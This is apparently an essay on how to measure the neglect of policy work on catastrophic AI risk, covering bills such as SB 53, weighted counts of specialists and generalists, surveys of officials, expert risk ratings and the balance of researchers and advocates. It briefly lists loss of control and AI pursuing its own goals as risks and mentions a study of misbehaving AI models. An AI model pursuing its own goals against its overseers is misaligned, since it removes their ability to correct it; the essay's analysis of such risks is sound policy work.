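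The EU AI Act works in a similar way. Companies must meet its duties for models with systemic risk, and they can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they do. A coder who recorded the code of practice as merely voluntary would therefore understate its effect.

A text doesn't always become important when it becomes law. Gluck and colleagues found that Texas's HB 149 copied its definition of AI word for word from a non-binding one by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. This gave the OECD's wording legal effect, but a shared definition does little by itself to prevent a catastrophe.

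Proposals can also lose their strongest provisions before becoming law. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's requirements for independent audits and for the ability to shut a model down completely, and New York removed its ban on deploying dangerous models. Illinois adopted an audit requirement two years after California's veto of SB 1047, so a provision that fails once may still succeed later. None of the three laws includes the shutdown requirement or the ban.

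These examples were also found by working back from laws that passed. A fair test would follow every non-binding text from a given year, including those that led to no law. For bills, a rough rate is available. About 9% of those that Gluck and colleagues tracked in 2025 passed, and MultiState puts the usual rate for state bills at under 15%. At a rate of 10%, the seven frontier bills would produce 0.7 laws on average. The 2025 sessions produced two frontier laws, but that is too few to show that frontier bills are more likely to pass than others.

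No comparable rate exists for declarations, expert reports and company policies. Until someone works one out, the most defensible approach is to give more weight to texts that contain a specific duty, especially one that companies already carry out. Legislators can copy such a duty into a statute with little change, but they can take much less from a declaration that governments should take AI risks seriously.

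## Whether attention without expertise should count

A raw headcount ignores how much each person contributes. It gives equal weight to a senator who mentions extinction in a speech, a generalist who writes a report on AI and national security, and a specialist who spends three months testing whether a model helps people make pathogens. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says congressional staff come to him with little more than "my boss wants to do something on AI". Counting their offices makes AI policy look more crowded and the specialists' share look smaller, but neither change shows how much work anyone is doing on catastrophic risk.

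### A weighted count

80,000 Hours already allows weighting effort by its relevance to the problem, and skill can serve as a second weight:

$$E = \sum_i n_i \, r_i \, q_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of people in group $i$, $r_i$ is the fraction of their time that bears on catastrophic risk, and $q_i$ is how much they achieve in an hour of that work relative to a specialist.

Suppose 1,000 generalists each spend a tenth of their time on relevant questions and achieve a fifth as much per hour as a specialist. If a full-time specialist has a weight of 1, each generalist has a weight of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so together they contribute as much as 20 specialists. That is 40% of what 50 specialists would contribute, even though there are 20 times as many generalists.

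That result depends on the generalists' weight of 0.02. If the generalists spent a quarter of their time on relevant questions, their weight would be 0.05 and the two groups would tie. The table shows the effect of adding 1,000 generalists to a field of 100 specialists, assuming logarithmic returns.

| Weight of each generalist | Specialist-equivalents added | Fall in marginal return | Original specialists' share of weighted effort |
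|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 20 | 17% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 200 | 67% | 33% |

Nobody has measured these weights, and a reasonable person could defend any row. Using the raw count also implies a weight, which is 1 for everybody, and counting only specialists implies a weight of 0 for everybody else.

### What officials know

Surveys of officials come closest to measuring skill. In *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed random samples of elected officials from American counties, municipalities and townships. They got 524 complete responses in spring 2022, about six months before the release of ChatGPT, and 504 in May and June 2023. Across both years, 54% of respondents did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs, and 57%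 thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years.

Officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. But their expectations of AI's effects showed no statistically significant change, so they apparently became more supportive without changing their view of what AI would do.

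Hatz and colleagues conclude that the surge of attention had not made local officials more confident or better prepared. This is plausible, but the 54% figure pools both years, so it can't show a trend by itself. It is also a self-assessment, and an official who knows a little about AI may feel less prepared than one who knows nothing. Local officials also have almost no authority over the most capable models, so their lack of preparation matters less for catastrophic risk than a similar lack in Congress would.

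More recent polls of legislators and their aides are small or don't measure knowledge. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports a March 2026 poll answered by 40 members of Ohio's legislature. Most used AI in their work, but 20% of the Democrats and 24% of the Republicans were undecided about which level of government should regulate it. The percentages imply that 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans replied, so only three Democrats and six Republicans were undecided. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57% of surveyed congressional aides favoured a mix of federal and state rules, but this measures their preferences, not their knowledge.

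*The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, offers a rougher but more relevant estimate. It sorts policymakers into four levels: aware that serious people see a big problem, convinced of it, actively working on it, and willing to suffer politically for it. The author guesses that at least a third of the policymakers met at international forums had not reached the first level. In the US Congress, 40 members had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, but the author counts roughly three at the top level. The count of attentive members therefore ranges from about three to 40, depending on how much commitment is required to qualify.

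The same post shows how much a measure of relevance can depend on the method. CeSIA searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance and found the word "takeover" in only one (0.1%). A commenter then used an AI model to search for the idea instead of the word, and found 108 submissions (7%) that raised loss of control or something similar. The post's author reread some of the submissions and replied that only about nine (0.6%) discussed extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence.

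### Technical staff in public bodies

Public bodies can make up for inexpert politicians by employing experts, but the US Congress has fewer than it once did. In written testimony to a House committee, Noveck (2025) reported that committee staff had shrunk by roughly 40% since 1980, and in-house expertise at Congress's three main support agencies by 45% since the mid-1970s. Congress also abolished its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, which had produced some 750 reports in 23 years. One of the support agencies, the Government Accountability Office, set up a science and technology team in 2019 to take over some of that work. The team has since grown from 49 staff to more than 100, so Congress's technical expertise has been recovering from a low base.

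Elsewhere in government, the use of AI has grown faster than the ability to assess it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report* (2026), officials told the auditors that they had limited access to data scientists and other experts who could evaluate vendors' proposals and check how well the systems worked. An agency that can't assess a vendor's product would probably also struggle to assess a developer's report on dangerous capabilities, though buying software is very different from preventing a catastrophe.

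The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a similar problem. In December 2025 it was seeking experts through federal hiring, guest-researcher posts and nonprofit partnerships to help with 17 tasks from the White House's AI Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. If the outside estimate of 10 staff is right, the center had nearly two tasks per employee. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, complains that federal hiring is slow and that the center lacks both a basis in statute and appropriate funding. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the center needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

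Britain has dealt with the pay problem more directly, by exempting its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits. Salaries might also give a crude estimate of $q$. If an employer will pay a specialist twice as much as a generalist for the same work, the implied $q$ for the generalist is about 0.5, not the 0.2 in the example. Each of the 1,000 generalists would then have a weight of 0.05, so together they would count as much as the 50 specialists. But public pay scales understate differences in skill, and some generalists couldn't run a test for dangerous capabilities however much they were paid.

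A generalist's attention could also deserve a negative weight, since a legislator who turns a misleading briefing into law may make the problem worse. When Congress lacks its own experts, it relies on briefings from companies, which want favourable rules. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, though not all of that concerned AI.

### What expert priorities can show

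Relevance depends on which risks are serious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Saeri, Graham and colleagues, is the largest recent attempt to ask experts. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts considered the same 24 risks that Hung and colleagues looked for in federal documents. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

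They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards, and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for five risks and the number of federal documents that mention each.

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards | Relative fall | Federal documents (of 684) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
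| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% | 123 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21% | 12% | 43% | 112 |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 39% | 21 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 17% | 9% | 47% | 38 |
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% | 58% | 251 |

By these ratings, power centralisation is nearly as dangerous as AI-enabled weapons but appears in about a fifth as many documents. That makes it a good candidate for neglect, in the sense of getting less attention than it warrants. Hung and colleagues compared document coverage with the same panel's ratings of how vulnerable each economic sector is, and they warn against treating the size of such gaps as a measure of how much attention is missing. Ratings and document shares have no common unit, and the scoring method itself makes most sectors look under-covered.

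The probabilities need some discounting. The survey counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and the cost threshold is a much lower bar than civilisation-scale harm. Some experts nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may be unusually worried. They also cite research in which subject experts gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did.

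Even with perfect severity ratings, we would know only where the stakes are high, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask how tractable each risk was. The estimates for the second scenario are a partial substitute, because experts expected safeguards to cut the risk from competitive dynamics by more than half, but the risk from power centralisation by only 39%. This would favour work on competition, although the experts rated the two risks about equally severe.

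However, the experts had only a one-sentence description of the safeguards, so they may have imagined quite different policies. They also judged a whole package of measures. Such a package could halve a risk even if one more lawyer or engineer contributed almost nothing, either because others would do the work anyway or because the package needed a law that nobody could pass.

### The comparison with Covid-19

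In a 2023 online discussion of whether AI safety was still neglected, one participant argued that pandemic prevention had remained neglected even though Covid-19 got about as much attention as any problem can. The Biden administration had asked Congress to approve a good prevention plan, but Congress turned it down as a low priority, and engineered pandemics still got little attention. The participant proposed judging the neglect of AI safety by whether media attention led to more than a few hundred people working on the problem, and whether governments would put it ahead of competing goals such as winning a race.

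The record on pandemics is somewhat better than that comparison implies. Congress passed a more modest law, the PREVENT Pandemics Act, in December 2022, which created a White House office for pandemic preparedness. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, though without the United States. Britain's October 2026 AI package also included money for biosecurity. Attention led to action, but the action was slow and seems to have been less than a disaster on that scale would justify.

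Lack of skill wasn't the main reason that work on Covid-19 did little to prevent the next engineered virus. Thousands of highly skilled people worked on the pandemic, but mostly on treating patients, making vaccines and managing lockdowns. In the weighted count, skill ($q$) was high and relevance ($r$) was low. CeSIA's head describes the same pattern in meetings with ministers' offices after Anthropic revealed its Mythos model. The news helped raise officials' concern about cyberattacks, but their concern did not extend to loss of control.

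AI safety has probably passed the first of the participant's two tests, since recent estimates put the field at a few thousand people. On the second test, governments have acted against particular models but have not clearly put safety ahead of the AI race.

### Votes, budgets and recruits

A legislature doesn't weight votes by expertise. In the summer of 2025, 99 US senators voted against a moratorium on state AI regulation. Jackson (2025) remarks in *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence?* that a survey of them might find 99 different reasons. Few of those reasons can have concerned catastrophic risk, so a measure of attention weighted by expertise would barely count the senators. Yet the moratorium they rejected could have blocked California's SB 53, which became law a few months later.

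Non-experts also help fund expert work. The White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte at a hearing in January 2026 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Only Congress can appropriate that money, and most of its members couldn't design a test for dangerous capabilities. Newcomers can also become specialists. CeSIA's head, who founded the ML4Good training camps, estimates that about 150 of their roughly 400 alumni now work at places such as the EU AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute. Some of them might have got there without the camps, but a count that gave trainees no weight would miss those who wouldn't have.

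The weighted sum hides this because it treats people as substitutes, as if 50 generalists could always replace one specialist, when often each needs the other. In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, argues that researchers and advocates depend on each other in this way. In his view, research on AI policy changes nothing until someone drafts a proposal, someone else promotes it and a politician adopts it, so the value of each researcher depends on how many advocates can use the research. From staff pages and LinkedIn profiles, Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1.

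Giving each researcher a weight of 1 and each advocate 0.2 makes the total about 214. Every advocate could then resign and the total would fall by only 5%. A formula that multiplies the two groups avoids this:

$$V = R^{a} A^{1-a}$$

$R$ is the number of researchers, $A$ the number of advocates, and $a$ the importance of research, between 0 and 1. Without advocates, $V$ is zero. One more advocate is worth

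$$\frac{1-a}{a} \times \frac{R}{A}$$

times as much as one more researcher. If research and advocacy matter equally ($a = 0.5$), that is 3.6 times as much. If $a$ is 0.78, the two are worth the same and the present balance is right. CeSIA's head would prefer something between one and three advocates per researcher, which implies an $a$ between 0.5 and 0.25.

This replaces one unmeasured weight with another, but people can at least argue about $a$ with evidence. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn from Green-Lowe's group that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Correcting this misunderstanding took a conversation and no new research. Of the 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 were with civil society. This suggests that advocates are scarce, although being outnumbered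 in a contest can also mean that each extra meeting achieves less.

There are several reasons to put $a$ higher. Both writers have led advocacy organisations, and Green-Lowe did not publish the list of names, so others can't easily check who counted as a researcher. The count also leaves out government staff, some of whom, such as testers at the AI Security Institute, can use research without a lobbyist to explain it. Good advocacy also uses research. CeSIA's head, for example, shows policymakers the same study of misbehaving AI models in every presentation.

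Critics also worry that advocacy can backfire by making AI safety a partisan cause or locking in a bad law, whereas failed research usually just wastes effort. One commenter on the CeSIA post doubted that today's best practices are good enough to be worth campaigning for. The author replied that the way to find out is to apply them. Another objection is that most ideas should be filtered out before anyone drafts a bill. Green-Lowe answered that it is fine to have five to ten times as many ideas as drafts, but not to spend five to ten times as long on the ideas as on the drafts.

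The need for repetition may be another source of increasing returns to advocacy. CeSIA's head cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations, and infers that officials need to hear the same message several times from independent people. If so, the third advocate to visit a minister's office could achieve more than the first, and funders would be wrong to reject a proposal because that office is "already covered". But the study is also consistent with the third visit doing as little as the first two.
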